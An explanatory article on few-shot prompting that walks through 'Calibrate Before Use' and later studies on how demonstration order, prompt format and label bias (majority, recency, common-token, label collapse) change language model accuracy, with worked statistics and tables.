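# Calibrate Before Use: prompt order, label bias and where to place information in a prompt

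## What is few-shot prompting, and how does a model's answer become a prediction?

Few-shot prompting is a way of giving a task to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The user writes a few worked examples of the task, each an input followed by its correct answer, then adds a new input without an answer and lets the model continue the text. The text given to the model is called the prompt, and each worked example in it is called a demonstration. A prompt with k demonstrations is called a k-shot prompt, so a zero-shot prompt has none.

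Few-shot prompting drew wide attention with OpenAI's GPT-3 model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, tested it with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as its input could hold, typically 10 to 100. On CoQA, a question-answering test scored out of 100, GPT-3 got 81.5 with no demonstrations, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with many.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) reported that these gains were fragile, because changing only the order of the demonstrations could take GPT-3 from near chance to near the best results then known. The paper traced these swings to label bias, a tendency to favour one answer regardless of the input, and proposed a correction. Its authors were Tony Z. Zhao, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein of the University of California, Berkeley, Shi Feng of the University of Maryland, and Sameer Singh of the University of California,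 Irvine. They posted it online in February 2021 and presented it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), whose proceedings list the first author as Zihao Zhao.

### Tokens, prompts and in-context learning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words are a single token, but words in other languages are often split into smaller pieces. For example, the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In another of the textbook's examples, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs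 the model again.

Classification needs only one step of that loop. The running example in *Calibrate Before Use* is a prompt for judging whether a film review is favourable:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The last line stops where the answer should go. The two completed lines set a pattern, so a likely continuation is a word like "Negative" or "Positive".

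In-context learning means performing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt. It doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever the model picked up from the prompt is lost when the conversation ends. Fine-tuning, the older approach, does change the weights, by training the model further on labelled examples of one task. Zhao and colleagues give practical reasons for using in-context learning: a new prompt immediately creates a new classifier, people without technical training can write prompts, and a single model in memory can serve many tasks.

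It is less clear what the demonstrations contribute. According to Jurafsky and Martin, they seem to help mainly by showing the task and the output format, and demonstrations with wrong answers can still improve results. Zhao and colleagues called it surprising that the order of the demonstrations could matter as much as the choice of demonstrations, or more. If Jurafsky and Martin are right, one would expect order to make little difference, since any order shows the same task and format.

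Their paper divides a prompt into three parts:

- The **format** is the template around the content: here the words "Input:" and "Sentiment:", the choice of answer words, and any description of the task.
- The **demonstrations** are the worked examples that fill the template. The paper calls them training examples, although no training takes place.
- The **order** is the sequence in which the demonstrations stand.

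Each part of the prompt leaves the user many choices. In the paper's appendix, Zhao and colleagues list fifteen formats for the same film-review task. One asks for "good" or "bad", another asks for 5 or 0 stars, and a third imitates the "Critical reception" section of an online encyclopaedia article. Two demonstrations can be ordered in 2 ways, four in 24 and eight in 40,320. Anyone who types demonstrations into a prompt picks one of these orders, usually without thinking about it.

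### From probabilities to a label

A label is the word that stands for a class, such as "Positive" or "Negative". Suppose, with invented figures, that after the final "Sentiment:" the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.30 and "Negative" 0.10. The remaining 0.60 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary, including words such as "Great" and "Mixed". The test program ignores this remainder and divides each label's probability by their sum, 0.40. This step, called renormalising, gives 0.75 for "Positive" and 0.25 for "Negative". The prediction is the label with the higher probability, in this case "Positive".

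The same method works for any number of classes. The paper used four labels for news articles (World, Sports, Business, Technology) and fourteen for encyclopaedia entries. The method also works without demonstrations. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the prompt is just the unfinished sentence "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is", and they compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Some of the paper's other tasks had no fixed list of answers, such as completing a statement of fact or picking the airline out of a travel request. For these, the program took the most probable token at each step until the model produced a line break.

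The recipe compares the probabilities of words, so anything that makes "Positive" a likely next word counts towards the prediction, whether or not it has to do with the review. A model might separate good reviews from bad ones quite well and still score badly, because something else in the prompt has raised the probability of one label for every review and put it above 50% for most of them.

Log-odds are a convenient measure of such a push. If p is the renormalised probability of one label out of two, its log-odds, as Jurafsky and Martin define them, are

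log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

where ln is the natural logarithm. Zhao and colleagues replaced "Amazing." in the prompt above with the string "N/A", which expresses no sentiment at all, and GPT-3 still gave Positive 61.8%. The log-odds are ln(0.618 / 0.382), or about 0.48. Zero would mean no preference, and an equally strong lean towards Negative would come out as −0.48.

Percentages are a poor measure of how far a model shifts towards a label, because the same shift changes them by different amounts depending on where they start. Doubling the ratio between two labels' probabilities takes a 50% probability to 67%, but a 90% probability only to about 95%. In log-odds, both are a step of 0.69. Renormalising doesn't change the log-odds, because it divides both probabilities by the same number.

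### Two senses of "calibration"

The "N/A" test explains the paper's title. Zhao and colleagues compare GPT-3 to a voltage meter or a weighing scale whose readings are off. If an empty scale shows 200 grams, you set it to zero before weighing anything. Contextual calibration, the paper's correction, similarly rescales a prompt's label probabilities so that all labels get equal probability when the input has no content, such as "N/A".

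In most writing on machine learning, "calibration" means that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. A weather forecaster is calibrated in this sense if it rains on about 80% of the days for which the forecast was 80%. Zhao and colleagues say in a footnote that this is not their goal. Having one kind of calibration doesn't guarantee the other. A model could split "N/A" evenly between Positive and Negative, and so be calibrated in their sense, yet give 99% probability to its answers on real reviews when only 80% of those answers are right.

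### Which token can draw on which

GPT-2 and GPT-3, like nearly all large language models since, are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called its representation, and revises that list layer by layer. Attention is the step that carries information from one token to another. In simplified form, a token's new representation is a weighted average of several tokens' representations, with more weight on the more relevant ones.

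Causal attention is the rule that this average may include only the token itself and the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin work through the calculation for the third token in a sequence, which compares that token with the first, the second and itself. Take the three tokens "Beautiful", "film" and the full stop:

| Token | Can draw on |
|---|---|
| 1. Beautiful | Beautiful |
| 2. film | Beautiful, film |
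| 3. full stop | Beautiful, film, full stop |

The representation of "Beautiful" is therefore the same whether the next word is "film" or "disaster".

In the sentiment prompt, the rule means that the model can use "Subpar acting" when it processes "Beautiful film", but not the reverse. Swapping the two lines reverses this. The model therefore builds different representations of the same two demonstrations depending on their order, and the probabilities after the last "Sentiment:" depend on those representations. Zhao and colleagues give left-to-right processing as the reason order matters. On its own, it shows only that order can make a difference. Experiments are needed to find out how large the difference is and which label gains from it.

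### Base models and their successors

The 2021 results come from base models, which are not what most people use today. A base model is a network that has been pretrained to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. It may treat an instruction as text to continue. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with GPT models, in which a model asked to translate "The small dog" into French produced an English sentence about the dog crossing the road. Demonstrations help because they turn the request into a pattern, which the model has learned to continue during pretraining.

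An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. It usually follows a plain request without demonstrations. Developers then commonly add a training stage that rewards the responses people prefer.

A reasoning model is trained further on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Jurafsky and Martin describe writing out these steps as the default behaviour of modern models.

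Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3 in three sizes, with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the older GPT-2 with 1.5 billion. Much of their detailed analysis, including the experiments on order, used the smallest GPT-3. They ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid programming interface, and the cost limited their main comparison to at most eight demonstrations. OpenAI scheduled the original GPT-3 models for withdrawal from that interface on 4 January 2024. Later researchers have mostly had to check the findings on other models.

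Reasoning models pose a more basic obstacle because the first token after the prompt begins the chain of reasoning. Comparing the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" at that point gives little information about the final answer. By the time a label appears, its probability depends on everything the model has written in between.

Developers may not be able to see the probabilities. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user writes that OpenAI has not offered token probabilities for any reasoning model since o1-preview. Other threads suggest that the restriction applies only when reasoning is switched on. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer could get the probabilities of classification labels from GPT-5.1 with reasoning off, but not together with a fixed output format. A post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* describes the same setting working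 on GPT-5.4. To repeat the 2021 measurements on one of these models, a researcher has to either turn reasoning off or count the final answers over many runs instead of reading probabilities.

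## How much can example order and format change accuracy?

The best-known result in *Calibrate Before Use* is that changing only the order of four demonstrations in a prompt could raise GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Zhao and colleagues tested the 2.7-billion-parameter version on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that a model has to label positive or negative. The two classes are equally common, so guessing scores about 50%. The researchers drew ten random sets of four demonstrations, kept the format fixed, and ran the model with all 24 orders of each set.

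Two demonstrations are enough to produce such a swing. One of their prompts, with the reviews shortened here, reads:

```
Review: the whole thing's fairly lame ...
Answer: Negative
Review: this quiet, introspective and entertaining independent ...
Answer: Positive
```

The model classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly with this prompt. Swapping the two demonstrations, so that the negative one came last, reduced accuracy to 51.3%. Zhao and colleagues attribute such swings to three biases towards particular labels.

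### How much of this could be luck?

Any accuracy measured on a limited number of test items is partly luck. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n items, the measured accuracy typically misses p by about one standard error:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a model that is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy on 250 items is 2.5 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst of many orders is larger because it compares the luckiest and unluckiest results. If 24 orders were all equally good, the best and worst would still differ by about 3.9 standard errors on average, or 10 points in this example. This is an upper estimate because researchers normally run every order on the same test items, so luck affects the gap only through the items on which the orders disagree.

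The 2021 swing is far too big to be explained by luck. Even on a test of 100 items, luck would put the best and worst of 24 equally good orders only about 20 points apart, and Zhao and colleagues found a gap of 39. Many of the differences in later work are only a few points, so luck is harder to rule out there.

### Formats, extra demonstrations and larger models

Zhao and colleagues also compared ten of their fifteen SST-2 formats, using the same sets of demonstrations. Some formats had higher average accuracy than others, but with every format, accuracy still varied widely from one set of demonstrations to the next.

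Some of the format sensitivity in later studies seems to come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared scoring answers by fixed rules with having a second language model judge them. For Google's Gemma 2, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 28 points under the fixed rules and 0.5 points with the judge. Fixed rules can mark a correct answer wrong because its wording is unexpected. This can't explain the 2021 classification results, because those were scored by comparing the probabilities of the label words, which always yields one of the labels.

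Adding demonstrations did not reliably raise accuracy, and the variance stayed high even with 16. A single demonstration could lower accuracy. On DBPedia, a task with fourteen classes of encyclopaedia entry, the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 36.0% with no demonstrations and 25.9% with one, largely because it kept repeating the label it had just seen. The 175-billion-parameter model rose from 22.0% to 79.3% when given one demonstration on the same task.

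Size helped much more on some tasks than on others. The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation, in percentage points, over five random sets of demonstrations. Each set was in an arbitrary order, so the figures combine the effects of order and of which demonstrations were drawn.

| Task | 2.7B, 4 demonstrations | 175B, 4 demonstrations | 175B, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2 classes) | 59.1 ± 10.2 | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 95.6 ± 1.0 |
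| RTE (2 classes) | 44.0 ± 1.4 | 58.7 ± 11.9 | 66.2 ± 5.8 |
| CB (3 classes) | 43.5 ± 11.9 | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 59.6 ± 11.3 |
| DBPedia (14 classes) | 61.0 ± 12.8 | 84.6 ± 5.8 | 82.3 ± 7.8 |

RTE and CB test whether a passage supports a given statement. The largest model's accuracy was close to stable on film reviews, but on CB with four demonstrations its spread was 19.4 points, wider than the small model's. CB has only 56 items, so published zero-shot scores such as 44.6% and 30.4% correspond to 25 and 17 right answers. The standard error on a test that small is almost 7 points, which inflates the CB spread but is far too small to account for all of it.

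### Good orders did not transfer between models

An order that works well with one model may work poorly with another. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, compared orders across four sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-3. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. They also ranked all 24 orders of four SST-2 demonstrations by accuracy on each model. The rank correlation between the 2.7- and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was 0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Patterns of labels, such as two positives followed by two negatives, transferred no better between models.

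The figure of 0.05 is weaker evidence than it looks. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on SST-2 with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across orders, but Lu and colleagues used only 256 test items, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points. When all the orders are about equally good, their ranking is mostly noise and can't correlate strongly with any other ranking. The fall from 88.7% to 51.6% is much too large to be explained by this noise.

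Since a good order has to be found again for each model, Lu and colleagues looked for a way to do it without labelled data. Most of the failing orders, they noticed, made the model give nearly every input the same label. Their method looks for orders that avoid this:

1. Build a prompt from each candidate order and let the model continue it, so that it makes up new inputs in the same format.
2. Pool these inputs and throw away the labels that the model attached to them, which may be wrong.
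3. Classify the whole pool with each order and record the share p of inputs that receives each label.
4. Score each order by the entropy of those shares, −Σ p ln p, and keep the four orders with the highest scores.

Entropy is highest when the labels are used evenly. With two labels, an even split scores 0.69 and a 90–10 split scores 0.33. Choosing orders by this score, called GlobalE, raised accuracy by an average of 13% across eleven classification tasks, relative to using all the orders. A variant that penalises overconfidence on single inputs gained 9.6%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on SST-2, GlobalE raised accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8%, compared with 86.1% for the four orders that were actually best. It did not change accuracy for the largest GPT-3 on the same task. The method favours an even split, which makes most sense when the true classes are about equally common.

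### Order sensitivity in newer models

In more recent models, reordering a few demonstrations usually has a much smaller effect. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, and fourteen open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. For each task, they drew ten sets of 8 to 28 demonstrations and tried each set in ten random orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points across orders and 2.3 points across sets. They concluded that order matters about as much as the choice of demonstrations.

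Both numbers are close to what chance could produce. With 500 test items and 80% accuracy, sampling error alone can contribute up to 1.8 points. But it can't explain extreme cases such as DBPedia, where the standard deviation across orders was 6.1 points for GPT-5 Nano and 8.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. So the typical swing is now small and may be largely noise, but some pairings of model and task are still very sensitive to order.

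The order of content other than demonstrations can also matter. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models prompts containing many items to process and placed items with different labels at chosen positions. The best and worst arrangements were at least 40 points apart for every model, and about 90 points apart for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. These arrangements were deliberately lopsided, so the gaps aren't comparable with those between random orders.

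### With hundreds of demonstrations

Models can now take far longer prompts than GPT-3 could, and order affects classification less when the prompt contains many demonstrations. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found that shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling 10 on every classification task they tested.

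However, random shuffles of a thousand demonstrations resemble one another because the labels are thoroughly mixed in all of them. Bertsch and colleagues also tried grouping the demonstrations by label, an order that shuffling would almost never produce. On a task with 151 labels and 1,169 demonstrations, this lowered the accuracy of a version of Llama 2 by 25.7 points. Someone who pastes in examples from a spreadsheet sorted by category would produce the same order.

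Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, tested models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro with many demonstrations arranged in random order, with those most similar to the test input first, or with those most similar last. Classification accuracy was 53.9%, 53.4% and 53.9%, respectively. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning tasks, it was 65.0%, 64.1% and 64.8%, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. Neither sorting rule improved on random order. These figures are averages, so they don't show how much accuracy can vary from one random order to another.

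### With worked solutions

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, report the opposite trend for reasoning tasks. In chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, each demonstration contains a question, a worked solution and the final answer. They put a fixed set of demonstrations in five random orders and calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across the five. It stayed low on classification tasks, but they report that it grew on reasoning tasks as they added demonstrations, for both ordinary and reasoning models.

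They then repeated the measurement with freshly drawn demonstrations. These are the standard deviations, in percentage points, with the solutions that came with the dataset:

| Model and task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
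| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |

Three of the four rows end higher than they start, but only Qwen2.5-14B rises at every step. Qwen3-14B is flat. Five orders are too few to measure a spread precisely, so the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. If the spread for Qwen2.5-14B had not changed, chance would produce a rise at least as large as the one from 0.83 to 1.58 about one time in eight. The repeat therefore gives only weak support to the claim that sensitivity grows.

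The Llama row also depends on whose solutions the prompt contains. When Chung and colleagues replaced the dataset's solutions with Llama-generated ones that had wrong final answers, the standard deviation fell to between 0.7 and 1.6 points and average accuracy rose.

A different experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that order matters here. An embedding model turns each demonstration into a list of numbers that reflects its content, so a sequence of demonstrations forms a path through the space of these lists. Chung and colleagues arranged the same demonstrations along a smooth path and along one with sharp turns, and kept neighbours similar in both. With 16 geometry demonstrations, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 80.4% on the smooth path and 72.7% on the sharp one. With 128, it scored 75.1% and 74.5%. The gap also narrowed for Qwen3-14B on number theory, from 6.1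 points to 0.9, but it widened in the other two pairings of model and topic. Order can clearly affect a reasoning model's accuracy in mathematics, but it is still unsettled whether the effect grows as the prompt gets longer.

### Searching for a good order

The simplest way to choose an order is to try many and keep the one that does best on labelled examples. Li and colleagues tried 128 random orders, picked the best on one set of items and scored it on another. Using a second set separates real effects from luck, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over. For Llama 3.1 8B on DBPedia, the average order scored 32.6% and the chosen one 63.7%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model averaged 65.8%. The order that did best on the test items scored 69.6%, but the order chosen beforehand scored 66.9%, so most of the apparent gain was luck.

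Random search gets harder as demonstrations are added, since 16 demonstrations have about 21 trillion possible orders. *PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) uses the results of earlier tries to guide later ones. It keeps a score for each demonstration and builds an order one position at a time, picking each remaining demonstration with probability proportional to e raised to its score. This is the Plackett–Luce model, a standard way of assigning probabilities to rankings.

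If three demonstrations, A, B and C, have equal weights, each of their six possible orders has probability 1/6. If A's weight doubles, A comes first with probability 2/4. B then comes second half the time, so A–B–C has probability 1/4. The probability of B–C–A drops to 1/4 × 1/3, or 1/12.

The search then runs as follows:

1. Give all demonstrations the same score.
2. Draw a batch of orders from the model.
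3. Measure the accuracy of each order on labelled training items.
4. Keep the best fifth of the batch.
5. Adjust the scores so that these orders become more probable, and go back to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, draw several orders and keep the one that does best on separate validation items.

A single set of scores can't represent a rule such as "B should come second, but only if A is first", so one version of the method mixes four sets. The table shows its accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over five classification tasks and five random draws of demonstrations. Random search tried as many orders as the method did.

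| Method | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order as drawn | 71.24 | 72.62 | 73.41 | 74.25 |
| GlobalE | 71.15 | 72.63 | 73.38 | 74.04 |
| Random search | 73.59 | 74.76 | 74.71 | 75.95 |
| Plackett–Luce, four sets | 74.08 | 76.06 | 76.54 | 76.77 |

GlobalE, the label-free method of 2021, gained nothing on this model and about one point on Llama 3.1 8B. Plackett–Luce beat random search by 0.2 to 1.9 points across the two models. Most of the benefit came from a few tasks. With 16 demonstrations, Qwen's accuracy at telling subjective from objective sentences rose from 76.6% to 85.2%, while on a film-review task it stayed at 91.8%. The method also works on tasks without a fixed list of labels. On GSM8K with four demonstrations, it reached 40.9%, compared with 35.5% for the order in which the demonstrations were drawn and 36.1% for random search.

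It needs labelled data and a separate search for each task, and Batorski and Swoboda tested it only on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Reusing an order elsewhere is unlikely to work. When Li and colleagues applied the best order for one mathematics dataset to another, it did no better than a random order. This is unsurprising, because an "order" in their test was a rule such as "put the alphabetically third example first", which has no obvious meaning for a different set of examples.

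### Does a large spread make a prompt unreliable?

Zhao and colleagues concluded that people who design prompts by hand can't expect consistently good accuracy from GPT-3. A wide spread across prompts is a separate problem from a low average, so this conclusion doesn't show that few-shot prompting itself is unreliable. On RTE with four demonstrations, the small GPT-3's accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, but it averaged 44.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. On SST-2, the small model's accuracy varied greatly with the order of the examples, but someone who had found the order that scored 93.4% could have kept using it for similar reviews.

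A person who uses one fixed prompt gets the accuracy of that prompt, and the spread in accuracy shows how uncertain they should be before testing it. A few hundred labelled items would be more than enough to distinguish a 93% order from a 54% one, but people often use few-shot prompting because they have only a handful of labelled examples. They risk using a poor order without knowing it, because nothing in the prompt itself shows whether the order is a good one.

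Sensitivity to example order and format also makes it harder to compare models. Adding test items reduces sampling error but not the variation from choosing one prompt out of many, so a model that leads by two points with one example order may trail with another, however long the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows that the usual confidence intervals omit this variation and are therefore too narrow.

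A small spread in accuracy doesn't mean that individual answers are stable. Two orders that both score 80% can disagree on up to 40% of the items, if each gets a different 20% wrong. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) ran Llama 3.2 3B with eight random orders and found that a very high proportion of test items were right under some orders and wrong under others. These changes may cancel out in a benchmark score, but they still matter to a person whose application or complaint is one of those items.

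## Which answers do models favour regardless of the question?

Zhao and colleagues traced GPT-3's swings in accuracy to three kinds of label bias. GPT-3 tended to give answers that were common among the demonstrations, answers that appeared near the end of the prompt, and answers that were common words in its training text.

Calibrate Before Use measures the first two biases by giving the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four SST-2 demonstrations, varying the mix and order of their labels, and counting how often the model then answers Positive. A prompt labelled P P N N has two positive demonstrations followed by two negative ones. The test set is balanced, so an accurate model would answer Positive about half the time.

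### Majority label bias

Majority label bias is a tendency to favour the answer that occurs most often among the demonstrations. When one class had more demonstrations than the other, GPT-3 usually favoured that class heavily. On a test split evenly between the two classes, a model that gives 90% of the reviews the same label can't score above 60%, even if it labels the other 10% correctly.

The bias also appears in tasks without a fixed list of labels. LAMA is a collection of factual statements with the last word missing, such as "Obama was born in". With four demonstrations, 50.2% of GPT-3's answers repeated an answer from the demonstrations. Such an answer was correct for only 24.7% of the statements, so at least a quarter of GPT-3's answers were both copied and wrong.

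Zhao and colleagues also say majority label bias explains why adding a single demonstration sometimes lowered accuracy. Recency bias could also explain it, because the only label in the prompt is both the most common one and the last one.

### Recency bias

Recency bias is the tendency to favour answers that appear near the end of the prompt. When two positive demonstrations were followed by two negative ones (P P N N), GPT-3 strongly preferred Negative, even though neither label had a majority. Recency bias outweighed majority label bias with the order P P P N, where nearly 90% of GPT-3's answers were Negative although three of the four demonstrations were positive.

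For LAMA, Zhao and colleagues compared how often GPT-3 repeated each demonstration's answer with how often that answer was correct. The last column shows the first figure divided by the second.

| Demonstration | Repeated | Correct | Excess, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20.7% | 12.2% | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| 2nd | 19.8% | 11.5% | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 3rd | 29.9% | 15.6% | 14.3 | 1.9 |
| 4th | 26.8% | 10.7% | 16.1 | 2.5 |

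GPT-3 overused the last two answers more than the first two. It repeated the third answer most often, and the fourth was the most overused only because it was correct less often. The "repeated" column adds up to 97%, almost twice the 50.2% reported for LAMA as a whole, so the two results must have been counted differently. Possibly an answer shared by two demonstrations was counted once for each.

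### Common token bias

The third bias, towards common words, doesn't depend on the demonstrations. On LAMA, GPT-3 often gave a common name such as "America" when the right answer was rare. On DBPedia, whose fourteen classes are equally frequent, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist" with no demonstrations in the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues attribute GPT-3's preference for some labels to word frequency. Across the DBPedia labels, GPT-3 tended to predict a label more often when its name was more common, with a correlation of 0.67. With only fourteen labels, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 0.9. The word frequencies also came from Google Ngrams rather than from GPT-3's training text. The result is strong evidence that GPT-3 preferred some label words to others, but weaker evidence that frequency was the reason.

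### How the biases combine into a shift

The most useful step in the 2021 analysis is the observation that all three biases usually have the same simple effect. They raise or lower the probability of a label by a similar amount for every input. For two labels, this can be written as

log-odds(x) = e(x) + b

where e(x) is what the model draws from the input x, and b is a constant push from the prompt and the label words. The model answers Positive whenever the sum is above zero, which is the same as a probability above 50%.

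In an invented example, a prompt leads the model to give two unfavourable reviews Positive probabilities of 0.55 and 0.64, and two favourable ones 0.75 and 0.90. At the usual threshold of 0.50, the program labels all four Positive and gets the two unfavourable reviews wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.68 makes all four labels correct without changing the model's probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues show this bias in a real SST-2 prompt. GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a high Positive probability, but raising the threshold for a Positive label from 0.50 to 0.68 would have produced 94% accuracy. In log-odds, this is a change from 0 to 0.75.

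This means the model had the information it needed, but the boundary was in the wrong place. If its probabilities had been unrelated to the content of the reviews, favourable and unfavourable reviews would have been mixed at every probability level, and no threshold could have scored much above 50%. Zhao and colleagues used labelled data to find the best threshold, but fitting a single number can't separate the reviews unless the model's probabilities already differ between them.

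The formula also suggests that a bias will do the most damage when the model is unsure. The bias adds a constant to the log-odds, which changes only those answers whose log-odds were already close to zero, so it should matter little when inputs are clear-cut.

### Testing the shift on newer models

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found an extreme case of a misplaced boundary in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. The model answered "YES" every time and scored exactly 50%, because half of the conclusions did follow.

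The model's log-odds for "YES" still separated valid conclusions from invalid ones quite well. In a random pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the higher log-odds about 89% of the time. But the average log-odds was 4.6 standard deviations on the "YES" side of the boundary, so even the lowest value counted as "YES". A new threshold, fitted on arguments with a different logical structure, raised accuracy to 81%.

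They then varied the wording of the question, the answer words and the order of the options across five models with up to 8 billion parameters. In 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average log-odds moved away from the boundary, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The problem was smaller in larger models. Qwen3-4B already scored 92.3% when restricted to the two answer words, and a fitted threshold added almost nothing.

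Zhao and colleagues described demonstrations as a source of bias in 2021, but here demonstrations removed a bias that was present without them. Four demonstrations moved the 0.6B model's average log-odds almost exactly onto the boundary and raised its accuracy to 82%.

Some errors don't fit the formula. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, one order of the options led Qwen3-4B to score the invalid conclusion higher than the valid one in about 97% of pairs. Adding a constant to every input's score can't change which of two inputs scores higher, so no threshold can correct these errors.

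*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found such reversals with ordinary answer words when language models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. For newspaper texts, the fully trained Qwen3-8B had a sensitivity score of −1.01, which means that in about three of four pairs of a human and an AI text, the model preferred the answer "AI" more strongly for the human text. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the two kinds of text well, so the information was present but the answers used it in reverse. The shift account holds for many prompts, but low accuracy alone doesn't show whether it holds for a given one.

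### Label collapse

In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) studied what they call label collapse, where a model's bias toward one label is so strong that it gives that label to almost every input. They tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Llama-3 and Qwen3.5 generate text from left to right, as GPT-3 did. The other three are diffusion language models, which start from blank positions and fill them in over several rounds.

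The prompts used 20 pairs of label words. Some suited the task, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, while others were arbitrary, such as "fast" for a favourable review and "slow" for an unfavourable one. Guo and Yuan arranged the demonstrations in four ways: alternating labels, all of one label followed by all of the other, alternating blocks of up to three, and random order. Both labels were equally common when the number of demonstrations was even.

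With eight alternating demonstrations, Llama-3 collapsed on 13 of the 18 pairs for which most of its answers were readable, and Qwen3.5 collapsed on 7 of 20. The table shows how often each model chose the first word of some of these pairs, where the ideal is about 50%.

| Label pair | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| positive / negative | 91% | 88% |
| yes / no | 100% | 100% |
| safe / unsafe | 10% | 0% |
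| circle / square | 100% | 100% |
| cat / dog | 100% | 59% |
| fast / slow | 95% | 53% |
| strong / weak | 59% | 48% |

"Circle" and "square" caused a collapse in all five models, while "strong" and "weak" worked in all five.

A collapsed model is easy to mistake for a merely weak one. Suppose a model answers "fast" for a share q of the reviews, regardless of what they say. On a test with equally common classes, its expected accuracy is

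½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

The q cancels out, so a model that always answers "fast" scores 50%, the same as one that picks labels at random. It would score 90% if 90% of the test reviews were favourable. Counting how often the model gives each label reveals the collapse, but the log-odds are needed to tell whether it still distinguishes the inputs. When Guo and Yuan subtracted the average log-odds in each of 45 collapsed conditions, accuracy recovered in 36. In the other nine, the label probabilities no longer carried the information needed to distinguish the inputs, and the model may have lost it entirely.

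The number of collapsed pairs probably reflects the prompts as much as the models. With arbitrary labels, a model must first learn from eight examples that "fast" means favourable, and it may fail to do so. The collapse with "positive" and "negative" is more surprising. Llama-3 scored only about 50% with these labels, while Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 91.8% on a film-review task in Batorski and Swoboda's tests. Guo and Yuan used one template throughout, and an earlier version of it, with a space after the final "Answer:", produced a bias in a different direction.

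### Is word frequency the reason?

If common token bias caused these collapses, models should collapse onto the more common word. Guo and Yuan checked the 14 cases where one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other. Models collapsed onto the more common word in 7 of them, as expected by chance.

The model's preference before it saw any demonstrations was a better predictor of the winning word, and matched it in 33 of 45 collapsed combinations of model and label pair. Guo and Yuan conclude that the preference belongs to the model and doesn't simply reflect how common the words are.

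Fourteen cases are too few to rule out word frequency, because the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 23% to 77%. The 45 combinations also aren't independent, since the same label pair can appear once for each model. But results were similar for three new label pairs. The models' preference without demonstrations predicted 7 of 9 collapses, and with an empty prompt the models favoured the rarer word in 7 of the 9.

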